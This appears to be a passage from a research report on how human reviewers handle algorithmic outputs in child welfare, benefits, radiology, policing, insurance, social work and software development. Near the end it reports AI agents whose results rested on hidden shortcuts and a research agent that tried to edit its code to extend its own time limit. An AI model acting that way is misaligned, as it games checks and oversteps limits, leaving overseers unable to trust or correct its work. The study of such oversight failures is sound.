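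Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has studied industrial disasters, wants managers to return to firmer rules. According to AMSJ's *Rules*, he argues that safety management has moved too far towards judging risks case by case, and that workers need the simplicity of rules. Hopkins accepts that both rules and case-by-case judgement are necessary, as do people on the other side, including the founders of resilience engineering. Their white paper on the new approach, which NHS England (2015) hosts, recommends combining it with the traditional search for causes of failure and keeping many existing methods.

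There are still strong reasons, however, not to blame workers automatically for breaking safety rules. Mascini asked the staff of a coke factory why they broke them, and their reasons cast doubt on the usual assumption that the rules are good and the rule-breakers wrong. Mascini adds that an investigator who already knows how events turned out can't judge them without prejudice.

The two sides disagree less if one asks what a particular step is for. The wristband scan is meant to establish who is in the bed. A barcode on the doorjamb cannot do that, so the workaround defeats the check even when nothing goes wrong. A mechanic who uses a better wrench than the one in the manual, however, may achieve everything the manual's author wanted. Dana's workaround is more like the doorjamb barcode, because one purpose of her review is to catch the software's errors, including those made with high confidence,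 and she leaves the file closed when the software's confidence is highest. The misread payslip, with its score of 82, is in one of those unopened files.

### From the ward to the benefits office

Researchers can study AI review with much the same methods. A researcher can sit beside Dana for a fortnight, interview her about particular applications, and compare the notes with the city's records. The nursing studies also give good reason to check caseload and broken tools before looking for careless people.

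Observation will reveal less about Dana's work, however, than about work on a ward, where someone who knows the procedure can see a barcode taped to a belt. Much of her work is reading and weighing, and an observer who sees her open a file for ninety seconds cannot tell whether she considered it or glanced at it with her mind made up. The observer may also not know the right answer. The Dutch students could compare each drug with a doctor's order, but to check Dana's rejection, a second officer would have to spend twenty minutes on the file, and the two might reasonably disagree.

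The larger difference is that a nurse usually sees the result of a workaround, while a reviewer may never learn that an approval was wrong. The nurse is still on the ward when the patient reacts badly, or a colleague on the next round finds the tablets. This feedback is imperfect, but it gives her some chance to learn which shortcuts are safe. If Dana approves someone with an undeclared income, the payments go out and that person has no reason to complain. A wrongly rejected applicant may appeal, but many people don't, and another department may handle a successful appeal months later without anyone telling Dana.

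Dekker's second model is therefore harder to apply to Dana. Under that model, an organisation should trust people who are skilled at adapting rules, and people develop that skill partly by learning when their adaptations fail. Dana may have used her range of 40 to 60 for two years and feel sure of it, but hearing of no failures in that time is weak evidence that the range works if she had no way to learn of them.

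Aircraft maintenance is a closer parallel than nursing because mechanics, like reviewers, don't see what happens to their work after it leaves them. Hobbs describes the Japan Airlines Boeing 747 that crashed in 1985, killing 520 people. Years earlier, a repair team had joined part of the rear pressure bulkhead with two plates where the instructions required one, which left a single row of rivets holding the joint. The aircraft then made more than 12,000 flights and passed through six major inspections before the bulkhead failed. The crash led investigators back to the repair, whereas the city has no reason to reopen the file on a wrongful rejection that nobody appeals.

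## What do caseworkers in public agencies do with an algorithm's score?

An observer could not tell whether Dana was weighing a file or only glancing at it. Some American child welfare offices are easier to study because a team discusses each report of abuse or neglect before deciding whether to investigate, and researchers have recorded these discussions. In another county, staff saw wrong scores for more than two years because of a software fault, so researchers could check who had followed them. The staff in these studies rarely simply followed a score. In three European systems, however, the available figures suggest that staff changed almost none of the software's outputs.

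### Team meetings in Douglas County

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses verbatim transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. The county's software used 460 items from public records to predict whether the authorities would remove a child from home within two years, and gave a score from 1 to 20. The chance of removal was less than 5% for children with scores below 9 and 35% for those with a score of 20. In a randomised trial, only some teams saw the score. The county filmed 52 meetings, and the 41 usable recordings cover 207 reports.

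Staff spent about twelve minutes on an average report. They read the family's history and the new allegation, discussed both, and reached a provisional decision. The teams with access to the score looked at it only after that.

When the score matched their decision, caseworkers said so and moved on. Mid-range scores frustrated them because they had to decide yes or no, and one caseworker called a 12 out of 20 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed how often children with each score had to leave home. A team could have used those rates to set a threshold, but staff talked only about the score itself.

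When the score contradicted their decision, caseworkers looked for what the software had got wrong. They said it gave too much weight to a family's past or to single factors such as alcohol, or did not account for the circumstances. One team declined to investigate a family with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the department had already looked into them.

Some of these objections were sound. The software did not take the new allegation into account, so its score could not reflect that a parent had just injured a child. Other objections were guesses by staff who barely knew the model. Their training had lasted three hours, some admitted that they had not read the materials, and several assumed that parents' criminal records raised the score, although the model did not use them. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which staff criticised a score that matched their own judgement.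 The software had the same gaps in those cases, so staff seem to have criticised it more to defend their decisions than to assess the tool.

Only two decisions changed after a team saw the score, both towards investigating. In one, a score of 16 led a caseworker to reconsider cuts on a child that the team had been inclined to attribute to scratching. In the other, a score of 20 made a caseworker uneasy about dropping a report of sexual abuse on the grounds that the child already had an open case. The team alerted the colleagues handling that case. Only some of the 207 reports came with a score, so two out of 207 is not the rate at which scores changed decisions.

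The researchers also found no statistical association between scores and decisions, which they take as further evidence that the scores seldom changed minds. This is a little strange, because a family in real danger should tend to receive a high score and also concern the staff, even if nobody looked at the score. Perhaps the sample was too small, or perhaps a two-year forecast and a judgement about this week's allegation have less in common than the county hoped.

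The staff knew that researchers would study the recordings, and the tool was new, but the order of events may matter more. Unlike Dana, these teams saw the score only after they had debated and reached a decision, which is close to the independence that Parliament's human rights committee wanted. This order probably kept them from simply adopting the score, but it may also have made them reluctant to reconsider a decision they had just made. The trial did not vary the order, so it cannot separate the two effects.

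### Wrong scores at the Allegheny County hotline

No ethics board would let researchers test reviewers by feeding false scores to a child abuse hotline, but hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, received false scores by accident. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which produces a score from 1 to 20. A call screener takes the call, looks up the family's records, runs the tool and recommends whether to "screen in" the referral, meaning the county will investigate. A supervisor then decides. If the score for any child's predicted risk of removal from home reaches 18, the tool labels the referral a mandatory screen-in, though staff can still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

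For some referrals, the software received zeros from the county's databases instead of the correct values, so it could score a family with a long record as if it had none. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right, and the wrong ones were usually too low. The county later recalculated the scores the tool should have shown.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the true scores across 11,802 referrals. Staff treated referrals with the same displayed score differently depending on whether that score was correct, so they were not simply following the screen. Where the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, staff screened in almost 60% of the referrals whose true score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. They screened in referrals that should have carried the mandatory label about equally often,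 whatever the screen showed.

The investigations suggest that these were good decisions. Among investigated referrals in the same 11-to-15 band, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low and to 15% of the others. The caseworkers who investigate do not see the score, so it could not have swayed them directly. But this evidence covers only the families that the county investigated. If staff wrongly screened out a referral, the error would go unrecorded, as would any error in Dana's unappealed rejections.

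The screeners could compensate for wrong scores because they had heard the caller and could open the same records that the software had misread. They did this one family at a time, without needing to suspect a fault in the tool. They were unaware of the fault, which lasted until February 2019, two and a half years after the launch. In the terms of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, they could disregard an output but did not detect the anomaly behind it.

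Staff were worse at correcting for scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear difference only at the top of the scale, where staff were less likely to screen in a referral if its true score was lower than the one shown. A screener can see an old abuse case that the software has missed, but it is harder to notice that nothing in the file justifies a score of 17. Staff may also prefer an unnecessary investigation to missing a child at risk.

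The evidence on the mandatory label is the most doubtful. In the 2020 analysis, staff screened in 66% of the referrals that carried the label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues counted the lower rate in the staff's favour. But the mislabelled referrals were less serious, so a lower rate would be expected even if staff relied heavily on the label.

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in a later paper also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, made a more telling comparison between referrals that were labelled by mistake and referrals that correctly had no label. Staff screened in the mislabelled referrals more often, and the resulting investigations were less likely to lead to services or to reopen an old case. There were only 41 mislabelled referrals, and neither difference met the researchers' own standard of significance. The results are a hint of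 automation bias at the one point where staff needed a supervisor's signature to disagree.

The reanalysis also adds a caveat to the favorable finding. The fault did not occur at random, so families with wrong scores differed from the others in ways that staff might have responded to regardless of the score. The main finding still holds, because staff who blindly followed the score on the screen would not have responded to those differences. The two papers' rates should not be combined, since the first reports an overall screen-in rate near 45% and the second reports 57% after the launch.

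Fogliato and colleagues also compared the staff's decisions with what the tool alone would have done if it had screened in the same overall share of referrals. Staff screened in 62% of referrals involving a Black child and 53% of the others. The tool alone would have screened in 66% and 51%, a wider gap. The staff's gap was narrower because they took account of things other than the score, not because they overrode the tool more readily for one group.

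### Experienced and newer screeners

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) comes close to testing whether only people who had done the job without the software could correct its mistakes, in which case the skill would be lost when they left. The study used 28,736 Allegheny referrals from December 2016 to the end of 2019. It divided the 76 screeners into 11 seniors, who had handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the tool arrived; 16 juniors, who had started afterwards; and 49 temporary workers.

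Seniors screened in more referrals than juniors at the same displayed score, even after the researchers adjusted for allegation type, the ages of the people involved and other details. Juniors followed the score a little more closely. Each extra point raised the chance of a screen-in by about 0.8 percentage points for a senior and 1.1 for a junior. Over the whole scale, that adds up to roughly 15 percentage points for seniors and 21 for juniors, a real difference but too small to call juniors obedient and seniors independent. The temporary workers, who used the tool least regularly, followed the score no more closely than the seniors did.

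Experience made no clear difference to how workers handled the faulty scores. All three groups were more likely to screen in a referral if its score was too low, and by similar amounts. Access to the records and the phone call seems to have mattered more than years in the job.

Cheng and Chouldechova measured how closely decisions followed the score, not whether the decisions were right, so the seniors' higher rate could mean better judgement or too many investigations. Supervisors also said they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff. The seniors may therefore have had harder cases even though the displayed scores were similar across the groups, because a difficult case need not have a high score.

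### What the screeners knew and what worried them

Neither statistical study could show why staff departed from a score. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) visited the hotline office about five years after the launch and spent roughly 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. They listened to 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation with the tool, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions.

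The staff knew things that the county's databases did not contain. In one case, the score seemed high because of a father's record, but the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but staff investigated because a caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative. Staff were also wary of "retaliation reports", in which separated parents repeatedly report each other, because each new report tends to raise the score whether or not it is true. The software also predicted events over two years, while staff wanted to know whether a child was safe now.

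The county had told staff little about how the tool worked, partly to keep them from manipulating it, so they experimented. They bet on what the score would be, and some ran the tool with and without a family member to see how much that person contributed. Their conclusions were often roughly right, but one screener said that the allegations had no effect and then watched the score rise after adding new ones. A supervisor once saw a score fall from 14 to 7 with no visible change in the inputs. Such episodes led some staff to think the tool was unreliable.

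Even so, staff sometimes followed the mandatory label against their own judgement. They knew that an analytics team met monthly to discuss how often they overrode it. Nobody had told them what rate was acceptable, but some believed they had exceeded it in certain months, and one supervisor did not want to "be accused of not using the tool". Staff also had to explain each override in writing. The designers meant this to encourage reflection and collect reports of errors, but staff found it tedious and seldom got a useful reply. Several recalled replies that only explained why the score had been right, and one concluded that there was "no point".

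Staff thought that they disagreed with the tool less than they used to. The reassuring 2020 result from De-Arteaga and colleagues may not reflect any such change, because it used data from the tool's first seventeen months. Thirteen people's recollections cannot establish a trend, but the early data do not rule one out. When supervisors deferred to the label, the caseworkers who investigated sometimes complained about pointless visits. The caseworkers could not see the score, so supervisors found it hard to explain the decision.

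### A compulsory tool in Wisconsin and a puzzling one in Denmark

The Allegheny staff could decide against the score, but *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) describes a stricter arrangement at a private agency that looks after children for the state of Wisconsin. Over two years, Saxena observed 80 meetings there and interviewed 20 staff. State standards required staff to use an assessment called CANS, which uses a caseworker's information about a child to recommend one of five levels of foster care. It also sets how much the state pays the foster parents.

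Four-fifths of those interviewed said that they had to use the placement CANS recommended, although in their experience children were more likely to settle with relatives. The tool also did not account for the shortage of foster homes, so it could recommend a placement that did not exist. Caseworkers then had to find a workable arrangement with no extra working hours. Saxena and Guha call this repair work, the extra labour of restoring decisions and procedures that a tool has disrupted. A record of the recommendation and the final placement would not show this work, just as records would miss many of the hospital nurses' workarounds. Staff did not object to all software, and three-quarters said that their decisions began from another tool, which the agency had developed around its own approach to childhood trauma and had spent heavily to support.

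Danish job centres had an algorithm that predicted which newly unemployed people would stay out of work for a long time. For *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021) held a workshop with about 35 caseworkers from several public services, interviewed a few from job centres and observed for nine hours. The caseworkers struggled to understand the prediction, and neither they nor the unemployed people could see what it was for. They did think AI could help them argue for a decision they had already made, such as by persuading a manager to pay for extra help or justifying a job programme to the person they were sending on it.

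Flügge and colleagues add that Danish systems attribute each decision to one caseworker, although colleagues often make it together. The Allegheny screeners also discussed surprising scores across an open office, although the protocol assigned each referral to one screener and one supervisor. Laws that refer to a single reviewer, and logs that list one name, may therefore misdescribe who did the reviewing.

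### Three systems with few recorded changes

From 2014, Polish job centres asked each unemployed person a set of questions, and software used the answers to assign one of three profiles, which determined what help the centre could offer. Clerks could change the profile, and did so in 0.58% of cases, according to ministry figures that the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, published in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015). The government dropped the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against its legal basis.

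In Catalonia, prison staff rate inmates on a list of risk factors, and a program called RisCanvi turns the ratings into risk levels, including one for violent reoffending, that inform decisions on leave and parole. The newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that staff changed 3.2% of the results. Spanish police use a program called VioGén when someone reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer completes a questionnaire, and the software assigns a risk level that determines the protection the police offer. A 2022 external audit by the Eticas Foundation found that officers kept the automatic level in about 95% of cases.

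These shares are much smaller than the one in Allegheny, where staff screened out 34% of the referrals with a mandatory label. Some of the European staff may have been rubber-stamping. Critics of the Polish system blamed lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. But a low share isn't enough to show rubber-stamping, because it doesn't measure how many outputs were wrong or whether the clerk read anything before agreeing. The Spanish figure also leaves out disagreement from officers who thought a level too high, because they could raise the level but not lower it.

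The systems also differ in who supplies the information. The Allegheny score came mostly from databases, and the screener compared it with a phone call whose content the software did not have. In the three European systems, staff entered the information themselves. A police officer who has just interviewed a woman and answered the questionnaire has already put much of what he knows into the result, so he has less reason to depart from it. If he thinks she is in more danger than the form suggests, he can also choose the higher-risk answer to a question he is unsure about, and the record will then show that he accepted the software's level. Nobody can tell from the share of changed outputs how often that happens.

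### Deference, disregard, selective use and adjusted inputs

Deference in these studies had less to do with trust than one might expect. The Allegheny supervisors who followed the mandatory label against their own judgement did so to avoid writing an explanation and attracting the analytics team's attention. The hint of automation bias in the hotline data appears at the same label. Newer staff were slightly more inclined to follow the score, but the clearest condition for deference is that disagreeing brings the reviewer extra work or scrutiny that agreeing does not.

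Staff disregarded a score when they could not turn it into a decision. This happened with middling scores in Douglas County and with the Danish prediction, which caseworkers did not understand. Allegheny staff complained that their tool forecast two years ahead, which suggests they had the same difficulty. The Douglas County teams still complied fully when they disregarded a score, because they looked it up when required and then carried on without using it.

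Selective use was the most common pattern in the American hotline studies. It appeared where staff had their own information, were allowed to act on it and had formed a view of the case before they saw the score. In Allegheny, selective use brought neglected facts back into the decision, and later investigations mostly supported the staff's judgments. In Douglas County, staff accepted scores that matched their own view and explained away the others, and no one checked afterwards whether the staff had been right. An override looks the same in the log whether the reviewer had better evidence or was protecting a first impression.

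There is less evidence that caseworkers adjust inputs to change the score. Running the Allegheny tool twice to see how it behaves is not manipulation. Only one of the thirteen participants described something closer to it, a reluctance to "go super crazy on allegations" when entering them, for fear of raising the score unfairly. Wisconsin caseworkers have a stronger incentive to adjust inputs because they enter the information, have to accept the recommendation and may need a higher payment to keep a foster home willing. Kawakami and colleagues cite earlier research in child welfare as reason to take such gaming seriously. One would expect it wherever staff control the inputs and cannot easily change the output, as with the Spanish officer who wants to lower a level.

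None of these systems operated under a duty like Article 14 of the AI Act, and the table shows what they had instead.

| System | Source of the inputs | Legal duty of human review | Recorded changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas County | Public records | None; county procedure | No count of scores rejected |
| Allegheny County | Mostly public records | None; county protocol | 34% of mandatory labels |
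| Wisconsin, CANS | Caseworkers | None; the state required use of the tool | No count |
| Denmark, job placement | Records and jobseekers' answers | General EU limits on solely automated decisions | No count |
| Poland, profiling | Clerks' interviews | General EU limits on solely automated decisions | 0.58% |
| Catalonia, RisCanvi | Prison staff | General EU limits on solely automated decisions | 3.2% |
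| Spain, VioGén | Police officers | General EU limits on solely automated decisions | About 5%, upwards only |

The general limits on automated decisions come from Article 22 of the GDPR, its 1995 predecessor and, for police and prisons, a separate 2016 directive. The three lowest shares of disagreement all come from systems under these limits, and the highest comes from a county with no such law. This doesn't show that the law discouraged disagreement, because the systems differ in almost every other way. But even where the law gives an agency a reason to involve a clerk, the clerk may change only one profile in 170.

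## What do reviewers do in hospitals, police operations, insurance offices and software teams?

A caseworker using a risk score weighs one number against a file. Other reviewers have to check a circle on a scan, a pair of faces, a batch of refused claims, a page of notes or thousands of lines of code, and some have only seconds to do it. Researchers have watched radiologists and police officers do this work. Social workers and software developers have described their checking in interviews, which are weaker evidence than direct observation. For insurance doctors, the public evidence is mostly journalism and the allegations of people who are suing.

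### Three radiology departments

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes ten months of fieldwork at a large American teaching hospital. Starting in January 2019, the researchers spent more than 500 hours with 40 radiologists, took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews. The radiologists often explained their reasoning aloud to trainees, so the researchers could follow it.

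The three departments used AI tools to assess lung cancer, breast cancer and the bone age of children with delayed growth. Regulatory guidelines required doctors to reach their own judgement before looking at the AI's lung or breast result, and the bone-age doctors did the same. This protects against what the radiologist Nina Kottler, in Knowable Magazine, calls "letting the AI change the radiologist's level of suspicion without realizing it". None of the tools' results came with an explanation. In every department, most of the AI results that the researchers saw differed from the doctor's own conclusion.

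The lung specialists investigated the differences between their own findings and the tool's. The tool drew circles around possible nodules, small spots that may be cancerous. The doctors re-examined each circle by enlarging it, changing the contrast, scrolling through neighbouring slices of the scan and looking at older scans. One doctor had overlooked three areas that the tool marked. After checking them, he rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. When the tool failed to load for another doctor, she called a technician and worked on a different case while she waited.

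Breast specialists each saw more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on a case. Their tool marked so many harmless areas that they usually just glanced at the marks. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it", one said. They also would not skip a biopsy because the tool had left a spot unmarked, so it could only add to their work. One radiologist called a patient back because of an unmarked spot, and a colleague who read the new images judged it benign. Giving the tool some weight might have spared the patient the extra test, though nobody can be sure the spot was harmless without years of follow-up.

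Doctors assessing bone age mostly kept their first answer after seeing the tool's estimate, although this had looked like the easiest of the three tasks. The doctor compares one X-ray of a child's hand with a textbook of standard images, one for each year of age. In published tests, the tool had agreed with specialists on whether the result was normal in over 95% of cases. But it gave its estimates in years and months, and the doctors could not see how anyone would get "11 years 8 months" from the X-ray. They looked at the same images again and learned nothing new. A technique existed for showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the estimate, but the hospital had not installed it.

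Only the lung specialists regularly used what the tool offered. The order of work can't explain this, because it was the same in all three departments. Nor can seniority or attitudes to AI, because Lebovitz and colleagues found no marked differences in either. The researchers suggest that doctors are more likely to question a result when the tool reduces their doubts, when they have time, and when they have other rich evidence to examine. This is plausible, but three departments are too few to show which of these matters most. The lung specialists were also under pressure to work fast, but they made time because they thought the tool found things they missed.

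Lebovitz and colleagues argue that a doctor who opens an AI result without engaging with it is close to automation. That is true of a doctor who accepts the result without thinking, but the breast specialists mostly ignored their results. Their patients therefore got an ordinary human diagnosis, and the hospital paid for a tool that slowed it down. The study did not measure whether the lung specialists' extra effort made their diagnoses more accurate.

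### Face matches on London streets

Live facial recognition cameras scan passers-by and compare each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. When two faces are similar enough, the software sends an alert with both pictures to officers in a control room, which in London was often a van. The officers decide whether the match is credible and, if so, radio a description to colleagues on the street, who stop the person and check who it is.

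For *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, Fussey and Murray (2019) observed six of the force's ten trial deployments between June 2018 and February 2019. They sat in the control rooms, went to briefings and spoke to officers on the street. Section 49 of the Data Protection Act 2018 barred the police from making a decision with serious consequences for someone solely by automated means, unless another law authorised it.

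The software produced 42 alerts that officers could act on. They rejected 16 and tried to stop the people flagged by the other 26, but lost four of them in the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 showed that 14 matches were wrong and eight were right. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, described this result as "81 per cent inaccurate" and reported that the force had attacked the findings. The 81% counts the 20 unverified alerts as errors, so it overstates what the study established about the software.

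Even if every alert that the officers rejected was wrong, they caught 16 errors and missed at least 14, a detection rate of at most 53%. They accepted the first seven alerts, six of which were wrong, then rejected 16 of the next 35. The first rejection came about halfway through the third deployment, when the software had matched a passer-by with a much older woman. Experience seems to have helped, although the watchlists, locations and equipment also changed.

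In briefings, senior officers told the teams never to treat an alert as proof of a match, but one briefing also described the technology as "100% effective" at spotting people on the watchlist. The teams also had little time to check alerts. At the first site the street officers stood so close to the cameras that a person who set off an alert reached them within seconds. Standing further away would have given the control room longer to compare the pictures, but they might have lost the person in the crowd. On another day the officers waited ten hours for a single alert, judged it credible and stopped the wrong person.

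To gain time, the control room sometimes radioed a description while officers were still discussing the match. Every time it did, colleagues tried to stop the person, even when the control room later decided the match was not credible. Fussey and Murray call this a "presumption to intervene". At the last deployment, officers in the van made it a policy to go ahead with a stop when they disagreed among themselves.

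By then the street officers also had handheld devices that received the alerts directly. The force intended the devices partly as a second check. But the street officers never rejected a match that the control room had accepted, and they frequently acted on matches that it had rejected or was still considering. They made the decisive choice at least five times and were right twice. One of the three people they stopped by mistake was a 14-year-old in school uniform, whom five plainclothes officers surrounded and led by the wrists into a side street.

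A second check reduces wrongful stops only if both officers have to agree. In London, either officer could start a stop, so the second check could only increase the number of wrongful stops. The EU AI Act's two-person rule requires this agreement, but its exception for law enforcement could cover an operation like London's.

The officers also had no view of their own before the alert, because it was the alert that drew their attention to the person. *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, by Fussey, Davies and Innes, uses the London trials and a similar one in South Wales to describe officers as intermediaries who interpret and act on a computer's suggestion. Ordinarily an officer notices someone and then decides whether there are grounds for suspicion, but with an alert the suspicion comes first and the officer looks for reasons to keep or drop it.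 Computer Weekly cites the paper as part of a growing body of research suggesting that facial recognition undermines the human safeguard. The paper's argument is good, but it rests on the same trials and adds no new observations.

### Facial recognition since the trials

The police now use the technology on a much larger scale. During a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed cameras fixed to street furniture, and the police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Officers monitor these cameras remotely, and the force plans to put them in the West End by the end of 2026. A separate trial by London's rail police scanned over 500,000 faces, cost £320,000, and produced one false match and no arrests directly from the technology (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*).

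One false match in half a million faces is far better for the public than 14 wrongful stops in six deployments, but it provides almost no evidence of how well the reviewers perform, because they had hardly any errors to catch. Arrest totals don't measure their performance either, since they leave out the alerts that officers rejected and the people they stopped by mistake. To learn whether officers judge alerts better now than in 2019, someone would have to observe them in the control room again.

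A court found that the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition complies with human rights law and contains effective safeguards, according to the force's own account, *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. Officers could still depart from that policy when they use the technology. Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* that the data protection regulator audited five police forces and made 107 recommendations, and that the forces accepted every one in full or in part. The regulator's call for clear senior oversight of the staff who use the technology suggests that it saw a weakness in supervision as well as in software.

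### Insurance doctors and batches of denials

The American health insurer Cigna used a claims system called PxDx. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described the system from internal documents and interviews with former employees. The software checks the patient's diagnosis against a list of those for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary. If the diagnosis is not on the list, the claim goes to a company doctor to sign the denial. No researcher has published observations of the doctors who used PxDx.

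Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, and regulators told ProPublica that they expect the doctor to look at the patient's records. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches without opening the files. "We literally click and submit", a former Cigna doctor said. According to company records, doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

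That average comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time for all 300,000 claims. Doctors probably did not look at each claim for 1.2 seconds, because someone who approves fifty at once has not looked at any of them separately. If ProPublica has described the records correctly, they are good evidence of nominal review, and stronger evidence than the low rate of changes in the Polish job centres, because the times are too short for anyone to have read a medical file.

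Cigna disputed the account, saying that PxDx is simple sorting software that does not use AI, that it speeds up payment for routine tests, and that it cannot deny anyone care because the review happens after treatment. PxDx may not use AI, but the case is still relevant to human review because a doctor can sign a list without reading it, whatever software compiled it. A denial after treatment can also leave the patient with the bill. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only about 5% of patients would appeal, so the doctors would seldom have learned of a mistake.

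In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). They allege that the company let software make decisions that their insurance plans reserved for a medical director, and that it broke a state rule requiring a thorough, fair and objective investigation of claims. In March 2025 the judge dismissed parts of the case and let others go ahead, including a claim based on the wording of the plans. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach, so the ruling let the patients try to prove what the doctors did but made no finding about it.

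### Social workers and drafted records

British councils have begun to give social workers software that records a conversation with a client, transcribes it and drafts the case notes. The worker is supposed to read and correct the draft before it goes into the record. For *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, interviewed 39 social workers across 17 councils in England and Scotland. Many liked the tools because they could listen to people instead of taking notes. Workers also described serious mistakes. One said a summary had referred to suicidal thoughts when the client had not mentioned any.

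Some interviewees spent only a few minutes checking a draft, while others spent much longer. These are self-reports, and nobody compared the finished notes with the recordings. The study can show that errors occur and that some workers catch them, but it can't give a detection rate because workers can't report errors they missed.

No law sets out how a social worker must review an AI draft. But data protection law requires personal records to be accurate, professional standards in England require social workers to keep accurate notes, and employers expect them to take responsibility for whatever they approve. Social workers are in some ways better placed to check a draft than any other reviewer in this section, because they were present at the conversation and formed their own impression before the software wrote anything. They should notice an invented remark about suicide. Omissions are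 harder to notice, as are hesitant answers that the draft has made sound firm, especially when the social worker checks it several days and a dozen visits later.

An error that one reviewer misses can mislead later reviewers who did not see the original events. Hotline staff in Allegheny County corrected wrong scores partly by reading the family's records themselves. If software drafted those records and a tired colleague only skimmed them, the next reviewer would be checking one system's output against another's and could not tell this from the file.

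### Developers and software agents

A software agent receives a goal in plain language, breaks it into steps and carries them out by editing files, running programs and using other tools. The developer therefore has to oversee both the finished code and everything the agent did to produce it. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025, but did not watch them work. All the developers used agents at work at least weekly, and twelve did so daily. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company.

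No law requires this review. An ordinary coding agent is not a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, and even for high-risk systems Article 14 does not require developers to read an agent's code. Dhanorkar and colleagues nevertheless write that oversight in software engineering is becoming a "strict legal mandate". The developers had practical reasons to check. One read and approved every line because colleagues would ask in meetings exactly how the code worked. Another, who was building a demonstration that nobody would rely on, was happy to let the agent "run wild".

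The developers interviewed did four kinds of oversight work, two of them before the agent started. They set limits in advance, for example by listing commands the agent must never run or by keeping a file of standing instructions, though some used the default settings. They also planned the task with the agent, questioning its proposals, splitting the job into small pieces they could test separately, and sometimes writing the crucial lines themselves. One had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent alone with a large project, because it would make a technical decision in one place and contradict it hours later in another.

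The third kind of oversight was watching the agent at work, which developers rarely did. Most never read the agent's running account of its reasoning, and those who did only glanced at it. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a task taking unusually long. Correcting an agent halfway through often failed, so some preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Developers could manage without watching because, in the summer of 2025, they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. This is riskier now that agents work for hours on larger tasks.

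The fourth kind was reviewing the finished work, which the developers talked about most. They found it tiring because agents produced a lot of code, and other people's code takes longer to read than one's own. After each correction, they felt they had to read everything again because the agent might have changed other parts unnecessarily.

They coped by using four shortcuts:

- **Reading the plan.** Developers who approved of the agent's plan assumed that the agent had followed it, and paid less attention to the code.
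- **Trusting the tests.** If the code passed its automatic tests, they took it to be correct.
- **Skimming.** They looked over summaries, file names and diagrams for anything odd.
- **Deferring on unfamiliar ground.** When they did not know a programming language or library, they tended to trust the agent. One had released a feature in a language he or she had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit".

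Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations to systems that are too fast and complex to supervise completely, and leave open which of them are safe. As with the nurses' barcodes, it helps to ask what the check is for. Tests that a person has written from the customer's requirements do much of what reading the code is meant to do, and may do it better. If the agent wrote both the code and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding. Reading the plan is a poorer substitute, because a reviewer also needs to find out whether the agent departed from it. Developers who defer to the agent in areas they don't know well remove the check where they are least able to notice a mistake. The study did not count errors, so it doesn't show how often any of these shortcuts let one through.

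Passi also took part in fieldwork at a computational biology laboratory, where scientists test agents on routine research tasks. Passi and Singh (2026) report in *The Oversight Fallacy* that the scientists let the agents finish and then work out what happened from the results and logs, rather than watching continuously. Sometimes an agent appeared to have completed the task, but closer review showed that the result depended on a shortcut or on misaligned data. They describe a similar case from the company Sakana AI, whose research agent was supposed to keep its experiments within a time limit. When some ran over, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit, and someone who saw only the final result would have had no reason to object.

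Passi and Singh regard a pause button or a request for approval as nominal oversight if the user cannot tell what the agent has done or when to stop it. This is a problem for the "stop" button in Article 14. The button works on a factory robot because anyone can see the arm moving towards a person. There is no such visible warning when an agent is changing a thousand files, and a user who had to approve every change would soon lose most of the benefit of using an agent.

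### A prior view and something to check it against

The table sets out what each reviewer had to work with.

| Output under review | Kind of evidence | Rule on review | Own view first? | What the reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung scan | Observation | Own judgement before the AI result | Yes | Adjustable scans, older scans |
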